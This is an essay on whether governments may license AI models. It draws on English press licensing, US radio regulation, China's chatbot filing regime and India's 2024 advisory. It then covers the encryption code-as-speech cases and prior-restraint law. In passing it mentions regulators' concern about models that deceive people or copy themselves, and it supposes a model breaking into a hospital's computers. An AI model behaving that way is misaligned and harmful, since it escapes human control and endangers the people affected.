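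The Act also regulated printing equipment. Carpenters had to tell the Stationers before building a printing press, and founders had to tell them before casting type. Landlords had to report any room they let to a printer. As master printers died, their number was to fall to twenty nationwide, not counting the king's and the universities' printers, and the archbishop and bishop would choose their successors. These rules look more like current AI proposals, such as Salvador's certified data centers, than the licensing of books does. It is hard to license a product that people can make in private without also keeping track of the tools used to make it.

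The philosopher John Locke wrote a memorandum against the Act in 1694, when Parliament was about to decide whether to renew it. He compared licensing to gagging a man in case he talks sedition, and said the same reasoning would justify tying his hands in case he turns violent. But Deazley (2008) explains in *Commentary on Locke's Second Treatise on Government (1690)* that most of Locke's anger was at the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers." The guild had a monopoly on the ancient Latin authors and sold bad editions of them at high prices. Locke thought it absurd for anyone to own the works of writers who had died before printing existed. He suggested that a publisher's rights in a newer book might last 50 or 70 years.

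Locke also proposed an alternative to licensing. Books could be published without prior approval, but each would have to carry the name of its printer or bookseller, who would be liable for anything unlawful in it unless they could produce the person who had supplied the text.

The House of Commons refused to renew the Act in February 1695. When the House of Lords tried to restore it, a Commons committee drew up objections, which Locke's friend Edward Clarke reported to the Commons. Deazley finds that the objections had little to do with freedom of speech. The committee thought the Act had failed in its purpose, that the courts could already punish treasonable books, and that the Stationers had abused their position to restrain trade. The Lords gave way in April, and the Act expired in May.

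The most famous victory over press licensing owed a good deal to irritation with a commercial monopoly. Few members of Parliament seem to have decided that prior approval was wrong in principle. Clarke led the committee that drafted the first replacement bill, which would have kept licensing for books on religion, law and affairs of state. Deazley attributes the bill's failure mainly to the booksellers, who objected that it did nothing to protect their property. Of at least twelve such attempts to regulate the press in ten years, only one passed, and it concerned blasphemy. The government could still prosecute authors and printers for seditious libel, meaning published attacks on those in power.

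William Blackstone stated the principle only later, in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Blackstone's Commentaries (1765-69) on Seditious Libel* reproduces the 1769 passage in which he defined the liberty of the press as "laying no previous restraints upon publications." He argued that a licenser becomes the "arbitrary and infallible judge" of every disputed point in learning, religion and government. But anyone who published something unlawful still had to face the consequences, and truth was no defense in a criminal libel case. Bird (2020), in *The Revolution in Freedoms of Press and Speech*, disputes the conventional view that Blackstone was accurately summarizing older law, and argues that he chose the narrowest definition available. American courts kept Blackstone's opposition to prior restraint, with occasional exceptions for matters such as films and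 nuclear secrets, and came to protect writers from punishment after publication far more than he did.

Blackstone's argument depends on deterrence. He thought licensing the press was unnecessary because nobody could abuse it "without incurring a suitable punishment." The threat of punishment is plausibly enough for a pamphlet, but advocates of AI licensing deny that it is enough for the most dangerous models. A person could accept everything Blackstone wrote about books and still want those models licensed. Blackstone also borrowed the line that a man may "keep poisons in his closet, but not publicly to vend them as cordials," and governments now license the sale of many poisons.

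The English precedent is a stronger argument against licenses with a broad test than against those with a narrow one. The English test of "good life or good manners" was hardly vaguer than the standard in the 2023 open letter from Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, which included "ethical" and "fair." A test limited to a few dangerous abilities would give officials less room to judge opinions, if they kept to it.

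### Radio and the public interest

The Secretary of Commerce licensed early American radio stations, but in 1926 a federal court held that he could not add his own conditions to those Congress had set. (The dispute over Commerce's letter to Anthropic raises a similar question about the same department.) Stations were then free to choose their own frequencies, power and hours, and the Federal Judicial Center describes the result as chaos, with widespread interference. Congress responded with the Radio Act of February 1927, which created a Federal Radio Commission to decide who could broadcast and to issue licenses lasting up to three years.

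Radio stations were licensed because two nearby stations on the same frequency drown each other out, so someone has to decide which one may use it. Preventing interference doesn't require officials to judge programs, and the Act expressly denied the commission any power of censorship. But there were more applicants than frequencies, so the commission had to choose between them. Congress told it to serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity," and what a station broadcast was an obvious thing to consider.

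One of the first stations to lose its license over programs was KFKB in Milford, Kansas. Its owner, John Brinkley, was a doctor famous for transplanting goat glands into men. On a program called "Medical Question Box," he read out listeners' letters and prescribed remedies for people he had never examined. The listeners bought them from druggists who paid Brinkley a share. The commission refused to renew the license, and an appeals court upheld the refusal in February 1931. Radio Doings, a magazine of the period, reported the court's view that broadcasting should not be "a mere adjunct of a particular business." The court said this was not censorship, because the commission had reviewed his past broadcasts and had not inspected anything in advance. Brinkley continued to reach American listeners from a powerful station just across the Mexican border.

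Unlike Brinkley's case, the next one concerned religion and politics. Robert Shuler, a Methodist pastor in Los Angeles, used his church's station to attack Catholics and to accuse judges and city officials of corruption. The commission took the station off the air. In *Trinity Methodist Church, South v. Federal Radio Com'n*, decided in November 1932, the same appeals court quoted Blackstone's rule that a person may publish freely but must take the consequences. It then held that the government could refuse to renew the license of someone who had used it to broadcast "defamatory and untrue matter."

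This seems a misuse of Blackstone. The consequences he had in mind followed a "fair and impartial trial," but here a licensing agency decided what was untrue. The penalty was also much heavier than a fine for one broadcast, because it silenced the station altogether. A license that expires gives officials a chance to silence a station every few years, even if they never read a script beforehand. If an AI developer needed approval for each new model, officials would have that kind of chance more often.

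The Supreme Court gave its fullest defense of radio licensing in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which had replaced the radio commission, had ordered a Pennsylvania station to give the journalist Fred Cook free time to reply to an attack it had broadcast on him. The Court upheld the order. It reasoned that because far more people wanted to broadcast than there were frequencies available, nobody had a right to a license comparable to the right to speak or publish, and the government could require a licensee to share the airwaves. Five years later the Court struck down a similar rule for newspapers.

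In his 1970s account of *Red Lion*, the former television executive Fred Friendly reported that Cook had worked with the Democratic Party, which was encouraging complaints against stations that aired conservative programs, hoping to make the programs too expensive to carry. The FCC gave up the fairness doctrine, the wider policy behind the order, in 1987.

Licenses still give officials leverage. In September 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, objected to remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel and suggested that broadcasters could deal with the matter "the easy way or the hard way." ABC suspended Kimmel's program within hours, although the FCC had not revoked a license or even opened a case against one. The show returned the following week. Critics fear that de facto licensing of AI would allow similar informal pressure.

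Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, argues that its licenses mostly served the companies that held them. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he writes that the agency has more than three million licenses outstanding, and that its demands for fairness and diverse voices gradually gave way to the industry's interests. He expects the same from AI licensing. He also points out that AI models, unlike frequencies, are not scarce. Chips and electricity are expensive, as printing presses were, but Larkspur can run its model without disturbing anyone else's, so the scarcity reasoning in *Red Lion* gives little support to a license for AI.

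Even on the airwaves, enforcement was never complete. Wheeler recalls that one illegal station the FCC shut down consisted of a laptop and an ordinary transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and he expects "pirate AI" to be just as easy with open-weight models. He is probably right about small models, but his argument is less persuasive for training a new frontier model, which takes thousands of chips and would be hard to hide.

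Wheeler's essay also contains a better precedent for AI safety rules, though he uses it to argue for standards without a license. The FCC sets technical limits for any device that emits radio signals, and the talking toy Tickle Me Elmo had to meet them. The agency regulated the toy's signal, not what it said. Such rules resemble a test for dangerous capability, since they limit a defined physical effect and every product that passes may go on sale. Having to choose among applicants led the radio commission to judge programs, and officials applying technical limits do not have to make that choice. The comparison fails on measurement, because engineers can measure a radio signal exactly, while tests of whether a model could help build a weapon are much less certain and leave more to judgment.

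### China's approved chatbots

China has gone furthest in licensing AI. Under its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment before it offers the public a service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity," which in practice covers most chatbots. The measures exempt research and services not offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not require a laboratory to get permission to train a frontier model.

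In China, a company must make two filings for a chatbot, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*. It files the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and the service itself through the regulator's provincial office. An app that only passes questions to a model already on file goes through an easier local registration. Related rules require providers of "deep synthesis" services, which generate or alter text, images or sound, to verify each user's real identity, for example by phone or identity-card number, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*.

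In China, a company that has to file cannot lawfully open its service until the regulator accepts the filing. This makes the requirement a license in the sense used here, even though the Chinese word for filing, *bei'an*, means putting something on record. In February, officials in Beijing announced as an improvement that the average filing now took two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

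A 2024 technical standard, since reissued as a national standard, lists 31 risks that companies must test for. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values," such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or damaging the country's image. Other groups cover discrimination, business misconduct and violations of personal rights. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions spanning these risks, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent.

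The model cannot pass by avoiding politics. It should answer another 500 questions, on subjects that include China's political system and history, and may refuse no more than 5 percent of them. The effect is visible in Chinese products. When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular abroad in January 2025, users quickly found that it would not discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

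The 2024 standard did mention the dangers that worry Western advocates of AI licensing. It told companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to the possible use of AI to make malware or biological weapons. But it set no pass mark for any of these.

Many AI services have reached the market under this system. China had registered 64 by December 2023 and 302 a year later (Cui, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, 2025). The total reached 748 by the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026) and 1,245 by October 31, 2026, with another 955 apps registered locally (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). Chinese AI services now have more than 700 million users (ABC Color, *China ya registra 1.245 servicios de inteligencia artificial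 generativa*, 2026). These figures count against the claim that any permit system must stifle an industry. They leave out the services that regulators turned away or that companies never tried to launch, since the notices list only approvals.

It is harder to say who gained, but large companies with a model on file probably did, since smaller firms that build on their models avoid the full process. The government certainly gained control, including over foreign companies. Apple, for example, had to complete a filing before extending its AI features to tablets and laptops in China, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). In the first phase of a 2026 enforcement campaign, the authorities took action against more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. That is over six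 times the number of services and apps on the official lists, although some of the 14,000 may have been filed.

Some American critics warn that AI licensing in the United States could develop as it did in China. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) argues that Beijing's registry began as a light requirement that applied after a model's launch, and became a licensing regime when regulators started withholding approval until a model's politics satisfied them. Loesel fears that an American government might likewise start by asking about cyberweapons and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy.

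The history only partly supports this. Filing did become stricter in practice than its name suggests. But the 2023 measures required adherence to core socialist values from the start, and China had already censored the internet for decades, so its AI rules are poor evidence that a safety test turns into a political one. American companies can also sue over censorship in independent courts, as Anthropic has done over the Pentagon's measures.

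Loesel is more convincing on how easily this could happen. A test for biological weapons works much like a Chinese political test. In both, an examiner gives the model a list of questions, scores the answers and sets a pass mark. Once an agency has the staff and legal power to do this, adding questions about politics would take very little work. If the questions were secret, as some of those about weapons would have to be, outsiders might not find out. A statute can forbid political questions, but Shuler lost his station even though the Radio Act forbade censorship.

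### India's two-week permit rule

India tried a permit rule for AI in 2024 and dropped it almost at once. In a March 1 advisory, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users any "under-tested" or unreliable AI model. Platforms also had to warn users that the output might be wrong and make sure their AI did not threaten the integrity of elections, with a national election weeks away. Shortly before the advisory, a minister had accused Google of breaking Indian law because its Gemini chatbot, when asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, had replied that some experts described his policies that way.

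The ministry did not explain how to apply for permission, which tests a model had to pass, or who would decide. It also did not define "under-tested," a word that could apply to any model. Startup founders and investors protested. The minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, replied that the rule was for large platforms and that startups did not need to apply for permission, although the advisory did not exempt them. On March 15 the ministry issued a new version that dropped the permission requirement and kept the warnings.

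The advisory is weak evidence about licensing for catastrophic risk, because the government was worried about elections and biased or false answers. It better illustrates how a rule about reliability can grow out of annoyance at a political answer. The mistake lasted only two weeks, partly because founders and investors could read the advisory and point out its flaws. American developers outside the process cannot do that with the Trump administration's unpublished framework.

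## Is an AI model protected speech?

English licensers approved books, which are plainly speech, but it is less clear whether an AI model is speech. In the United States, the First Amendment forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. If a model is speech, courts would start with heavy suspicion of a law that requires permission to release it. Congress can license a model much as it licenses aircraft if the model is only a machine.

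Courts may not give one answer for the whole model, because a licensing law could affect four different things. Suppose Larkspur needs approval before it releases a model:

- Larkspur's engineers wrote the training code, the programs that carry out the learning procedure. Other engineers can read it.
- The training run produced the weights, which nobody wrote and nobody can read.
- The model's outputs are the answers it gives to customers, often in ordinary English.
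- Customers may have a right of their own to receive information, whoever or whatever produced it.

Even if one of these is protected, the government may still be able to regulate it. When a rule restricts speech because of its content, courts usually apply *strict scrutiny*, under which the rule must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. A *content-neutral rule*, which applies regardless of what anyone is saying, faces a milder test called *intermediate scrutiny*. The rule must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and must not restrict much more speech than that interest requires. The Supreme Court used a test like this in 1968 to uphold a ban on burning draft cards.

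Lawyers on both sides of the AI debate start from a 1990s dispute over a government rule that required a license to publish certain computer programs on the internet.

### The encryption cases

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Officials feared that foreign governments and terrorists would use it to hide from American intelligence. The State Department therefore put encryption software on its list of munitions, alongside tanks and body armor, and required a license to export it.

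Philip Karn's *The Applied Cryptography Case: Only Americans Can Type!* recounts his dispute with the State Department over its export rules. In 1994 he asked whether the rules covered *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that printed the code for several encryption methods, and the department replied that they did not. Karn then asked about a diskette containing the same code, and the department classified the diskette as a "defense article."

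Karn sued and lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia assumed without deciding that the First Amendment protected the code. He found the control content-neutral because officials were worried about the code's use for hiding messages, not the ideas in it. He applied the milder test, which the government passed. Karn objected that foreigners could get the same software elsewhere, but Richey refused to second-guess the President's judgment on foreign policy. A judge who followed Richey would not weigh Anthropic's similar point about Fable and weaker models.

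The appeals court never reviewed that reasoning. President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department in late 1996, so in *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997) the D.C. Circuit sent the case back for the trial court to consider the new rules.

Daniel Bernstein was more successful, at least for a while. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he designed an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in an academic paper, two short programs, and English instructions for writing such a program. He was partly making a political point. The export rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which condense data into a short code, and Snuffle showed how to turn a hash function into encryption. The State Department told Bernstein he needed a license to publish any of the three descriptions, although it later dropped that requirement for the paper.

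Bernstein sued in February 1995. Judge Marilyn Patel held in April 1996 that source code is speech, and later struck down the State Department's rules and then the Commerce Department's. *Source code* is a program written in a language that trained people can read. Other software translates it into *object code*, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, decided on May 6, 1999, the Ninth Circuit upheld Patel's judgment by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer without conveying information to anyone. Fletcher replied that expression does not lose its protection because it has some "functionality", and noted that computers would soon respond to spoken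 commands too.

Fletcher's opinion also depended heavily on how the licensing system worked. Officials decided case by case whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but the deadline no longer applied if they referred the application to the President, and no court could review a refusal. The court held only that this system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because it applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials unlimited discretion and lacked procedural safeguards. It did not hold that all software is expressive: "Much of it surely is not." In a footnote, the court took no position on object code, because Snuffle involved none and nobody had offered evidence that cryptographers use it to communicate.

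Judge T.G. Nelson, who dissented, thought most people want encryption code in order to encrypt things. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules as they applied to his academic work, but would not have struck them down for everyone.

A majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges voted for a larger panel to rehear the case, and on September 30, less than five months after issuing the opinion, the court withdrew it. Lawyers still cite its reasoning, but the opinion binds no court. The rehearing never happened, because in January 2000 the government changed its rules so that people could, in effect, freely export publicly available encryption source code. Karn then let his case end, saying that for practical purposes he had everything he wanted.

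Bernstein continued the lawsuit because he thought the new rules were still too burdensome. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of them. He said regulators did not want researchers "sending us an e-mail every time they change something in an algorithm," according to a press release reproduced in *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003). Patel relied on these promises and ruled for the government in July 2003 without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. According to *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Clearinghouse's history of the litigation, she found that Bernstein lacked standing to sue because he faced no concrete threat.

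Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him in 1997 that four of his five programs fell under its export controls. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but he would need a license to export an electronic copy if it contained controlled software. A trial judge rejected his challenge, reasoning that encryption code is mainly functional.

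In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley*. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas about programming. The code's function matters when a court decides how far the government may regulate it. For that decision, the judges pointed to intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the harms it fears are "real, not merely conjectural." They added that national security can outweigh free speech, but did not decide whether it did in this case. They sent the case back for the trial court to consider the relaxed rules.

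*Junger* is still the leading decision on encryption and speech. EFF, which represented Bernstein, says these cases helped establish that "code is speech." That fairly describes their influence, but the surviving law is narrower. One appeals court has held that the First Amendment covers encryption source code, and no ruling that the government may not require a license to export it has survived appeal.

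The government avoided such a ruling by moving the controls to another department, loosening them, and then promising not to enforce what was left. In 2026, Lutnick similarly withdrew the Anthropic controls soon after a customer sued. Whatever his reasons were, the government may change a rule before a developer can get a court to settle the question.

### DVDs and plastic guns

Later cases show that a publisher can establish that code is speech and still be barred from distributing it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued over a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The appeals court in New York agreed that the First Amendment applied to the program, but distinguished what the program expressed from what it did. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, notes that the court upheld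 an order against distributing the code because the order was content-neutral and affected speech only incidentally.

The dispute over 3D-printed guns was closer to the encryption cases. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files online for 3D-printing gun parts, and the State Department told it the files might need approval under arms-export rules. The company sued and asked the courts to suspend the restriction while the case continued. In 2016 a divided appeals court refused, mainly because of the risk to national security, and did not decide whether the company was likely to win its free-speech claim. The dissenting judge relied on *Corley*, as Rozenshtein mentions. The federal government settled in 2018.

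The feared AI models are more like a gun file than like Snuffle, Bernstein's program. Snuffle was incomplete and could not encrypt anything by itself, while a gun file is useful mainly because a machine can execute it.

### Are model weights speech?

Requiring a license to release an open-weight model would directly control the distribution of its weights. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that the First Amendment does not generally protect this distribution, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, while weights mainly control what a machine does. He compares the code for a toy model, which anyone with a little training can follow, with its weights, a block of numbers that would baffle an expert. A real model has billions of these numbers, and people can learn what they mean only by running the model or analyzing it with other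 software.

Rozenshtein argues that weights are not speech merely because they convey information about the model. He borrows an example from Orin Kerr, another law professor, who was criticizing *Junger*. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make the padlock speech. If it did, everything would be speech, since every object conveys information about itself.

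Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, agree about weights but think the First Amendment probably does protect training code, because engineers write it, read it and discuss it. They concede this even though they consider approval regulation a sound policy. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose design is partly expressive and partly functional. They also suggest that a company's private code may raise different concerns from code an academic wants to publish.

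However, requiring a license to train a model need not restrict the training code. Larkspur could publish its programs and present them at conferences while it waited for permission to run them on thousands of chips. Running a program in a data center does not communicate it to anyone. A rule against publishing the code, or the research behind it, would be much closer to the restriction Bernstein challenged.

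Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit held was not speech. That overstates the precedent, because the court expressly left the question open. The comparison may still be a good one, but it leaves the status of weights unsettled. More recently, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) also argued in *Securing the Weights* that sharing weights is conduct and that any speech rights belong to the outputs.

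Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, takes the opposite view, that weights have a stronger claim to protection than code. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024), he points out that algorithms are instructions, and courts usually apply only the milder test to rules about spreading instructions. Weights are data, and in a language model they represent patterns in a huge body of writing, all of it speech, which people have selected and arranged. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. Paradis therefore thinks laws aimed at the size, development or release of language models should face strict scrutiny.

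Paradis does not think it matters that people cannot read weights, since nobody can read the marks on a CD either. This comparison seems weak, because a CD player plays back the recording that someone put on the disc, whereas a model can produce sentences that appear nowhere in its training data. Paradis accepts that a model transforms its training data far more than ordinary compression would, but asks at what point the transformation would remove constitutional protection. His critics have not given a precise answer.

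His argument about selection is more persuasive. If a law told Larkspur to leave certain political opinions out of its training data, it would interfere with an editorial choice, even if the resulting weights were not speech. But a rule for every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations applies regardless of the opinions in the data. Such a rule could still burden speech, and a court might well apply intermediate scrutiny, but strict scrutiny seems hard to justify. Even Paradis says that the government could still regulate language models under strict scrutiny, and that it has sometimes passed that test in national-security cases.

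Much may also depend on who is publishing and why. An academic who releases a small model so colleagues can study how it works resembles Bernstein more than Larkspur does. Rozenshtein also accepts that the First Amendment would apply if someone published weights to protest AI regulation, though he thinks the government could still win under the milder test. Judge Nelson's approach in *Bernstein* would suit such cases, since it lets a person claim protection for a particular use without the court striking down the whole licensing system.

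### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

Regulators would judge a model largely by what it produces, so a license's tests could restrict speech even if the weights are not speech. Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argue in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that an AI model's output is generally not any human's speech. ChatGPT can describe the mating behavior of the western corn rootworm, which OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing about, and it can say that Paul is the best Beatle when neither the company nor the user agrees. The article treats a general-purpose model as a tool for expression, which gets some protection but less than speech itself.

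Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein were defending SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. It would have required developers of the largest models to certify that they could reasonably exclude certain extremely dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a weapon that could cause mass casualties, or else take precautions against their use. They think this requirement would pass intermediate scrutiny, even if no developer could meet the standard for a time. They compare it to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it prevents protesters from burning effigies. But they agree that a law forbidding AI systems to criticize the government would be unconstitutional, and that officials could not reject every safety certificate unread or set impossible standards to block models.

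Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, thinks developers express themselves through a model. In *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), he observes that companies choose the training data, set the model's goals and decide what it should refuse. He compares this to editing a newspaper. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court said that social media companies engage in protected expression when they decide which posts to show, remove or label. Barthold also recalls the 2024 scandal in which Google's image generator produced black Nazis and Asian Vikings. He says people blamed Google because they understood that the pictures reflected its choices.

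The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of chatbot answers. Google deliberately shaped how its model treats race and history, so a law regulating that treatment would interfere with Google's choices. Nobody at OpenAI chose the sentence about the rootworm. Barthold considers this irrelevant, because Jackson Pollock did not know exactly where his paint would land either. But Pollock made each painting and chose to exhibit it, while a chatbot company never sees most of the answers its model gives.

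Mark and Scher offer a third view, that the speech belongs to the user. Someone who uses a model to write a pamphlet is speaking through it, even if the model does not follow the instructions perfectly. This seems right for the pamphlet, and it gives Larkspur's customers a claim that does not depend on Larkspur's intentions. The view works less well for a model that acts with little supervision. If Larkspur's model breaks into a hospital's computers, it has sent commands to a machine, and the user has not expressed an opinion to anyone.

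A federal judge in Florida considered the question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A teenager had killed himself after talking to a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character, and his mother sued the company that ran it. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, but Judge Anne Conway refused. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech," and doubted that any human had made an expressive choice behind the chatbot's words. She drew on a separate opinion in *Moody*, in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised the same doubt about companies that let AI decide which posts to remove.

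Barthold calls Conway's conclusion wrong in law and logic, and complains that Barrett had only asked a question. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The ruling was an early decision by one trial judge in a suit over a death, and it offers little guidance on whether Congress could require a license for a model.

### The right to read

Barthold argues mainly from readers' rights, which he thinks would apply even if a chatbot's words were nobody's speech. The Supreme Court has held several times that people have a right to receive information and ideas. In *Smith v. California* (1959), it struck down an ordinance that made a bookseller liable for an obscene book without proof that he knew what was in it. The Court reasoned that a bookseller who feared liability would stock fewer books, so the public would lose access to lawful ones. Barthold thinks the government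 would similarly restrict readers if it pressed AI companies to limit what their models produce. EFF also argues that freedom of expression requires access to AI tools, though it accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules.

Even Rozenshtein accepts part of this argument. The government could not ban a video game just because its object code is unreadable, and he allows that a rule about weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model. He doubts that such a rule usually would, since most people use models that run on a company's servers and never need the weights. But the controls of June 2026 also cut off customers of models run that way. Customers cut off like this would have a stronger claim than the company has over its weights.

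Still, the right to receive information is unlikely to defeat every license. A user who wants Larkspur's latest model can read books, search the web and ask older models, so a delay of a few weeks restricts much less than an order to remove a subject from every chatbot. Courts would also treat a rule against explaining how to build a biological weapon differently from a rule against discussing immigration. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, tells readers who would trust the government with such decisions to imagine their enemies running it. That warning, like the history of press licensing, is mostly an argument against broad licensing tests.

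*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) may be the most relevant Supreme Court case because it concerned information from a foreign adversary. Under a federal law, the Post Office held mail it judged to be foreign "communist political propaganda" unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont had been sent an issue of the *Peking Review*. The Court struck down the requirement because it burdened the addressee's First Amendment rights. The Court did not need to decide whether the Chinese publisher had any rights.

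Chinese open-weight models raise a similar problem. If Congress forbade Americans to download them because they repeat the Communist Party's views or refuse to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square, readers would have a strong objection under *Lamont*. A ban is a heavier burden than having to return a postcard to receive mail, the requirement struck down in that case. The fact that nobody can read the weights would not help the government much, because people download them partly to read what the models produce.

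Congress would have a better case if it acted for security reasons. A Chinese model might write code with hidden flaws, which a magazine cannot do. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or stop operating it in the United States. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, but accepted the government's concern that China could collect data on American users. That reasoning fits a chatbot on a Chinese server better than an open-weight model, which an American can run at home without sending data to China.

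The main proposal in Congress so far is much narrower than a ban. In a report of November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). The government has wide freedom to choose the tools contractors use for its work. A rule for private power companies would need more justification, but an engineer at one could still download the model at home. *Lamont* would matter much more if Congress tried to stop that.

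## When may a government require permission before publication?

Even if a court decided that the First Amendment protects Larkspur's new model, Larkspur could still lose, because American law allows some prior restraints. Courts apply a strong presumption against them, and what the government must do to overcome it depends partly on the form of the restraint.

A ban usually targets a particular publication, as when officials learn what a newspaper is about to print and ask a judge to forbid it. A permit system covers everyone in advance. Anyone who wants to show a film or hold a march must first apply to an official and wait for approval. AI licensing proposals are permit systems. A law that made certain AI research secret would work more like a ban, and so would a final refusal to let Larkspur publish its weights.

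### Troop ships and the Pentagon Papers

The Supreme Court set out the modern rule on bans in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A state law let judges shut down any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper, and a county prosecutor had used it against Jay Near's Minneapolis weekly, which mixed accusations of official corruption with attacks on Jews. By five votes to four, the Court struck down the law. The officials Near had attacked could sue him after publication, as Blackstone would have allowed, but could not stop him from publishing. The Court left room for a few exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime.

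In 1971 the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused by six votes to three. Its short unsigned opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. The test lawyers now quote comes from a separate opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, which one other justice joined. Stewart could not say that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or ..." Mark and Scher present this test as the Court's standard, which overstates its authority a little, although judges have relied on it since.

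Few AI models would meet that test. An enemy submarine can use a sailing date at once, but Larkspur's weights would cause a catastrophe only if somebody downloaded them, got past the safeguards, made a weapon and then used it. The government might show that this was possible, or even likely, but the test requires it to show that the harm would "surely" follow.

### The hydrogen-bomb article

One judge has found a publication dangerous enough to ban. In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, asked the Department of Energy to check the technical accuracy of "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It," an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland. Officials replied that parts of the article were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued on March 8.

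The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, under which all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons is "Restricted Data" unless officials have declassified it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it exists, even if a physicist works it out without ever seeing a government document. The Act forbids people to disclose such data if they have reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and it lets the government ask a court for an injunction.

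In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Robert Warren, a federal trial judge in Wisconsin, granted an injunction against publishing a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that nobody builds a hydrogen bomb "in the basement" and that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide. But the physicist Hans Bethe had sworn that the article's main design ideas did not appear in the public literature, and Warren thought it might help a medium-sized country get the bomb sooner, when only five countries had one. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case because those documents were historical and no specific statute had forbidden the newspapers to print them.

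Warren's main reason was the "disparity of risk." Wrongly stopping the magazine would infringe its rights, but a later court could correct that error, whereas wrongly letting it publish might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." Advocates of AI licensing reason similarly when they stress that nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released. But Warren never estimated how likely the article was to lead to a nuclear war. A judge who compares only the size of the two possible mistakes will nearly always side with a government that fears a catastrophe, however small the chance of one.

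The injunction covered more than the article. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, complained in a talk archived by the public-radio network MPR (1979) that he could not discuss the article's specific contents in public or confirm whether other published accounts were right. Meanwhile, the secret was getting out. The *Milwaukee Sentinel* sent a reporter to search public libraries and printed what he found. It also emerged that two government reports, one containing all three of the bomb's key ideas, had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years because officials had declassified them by mistake.

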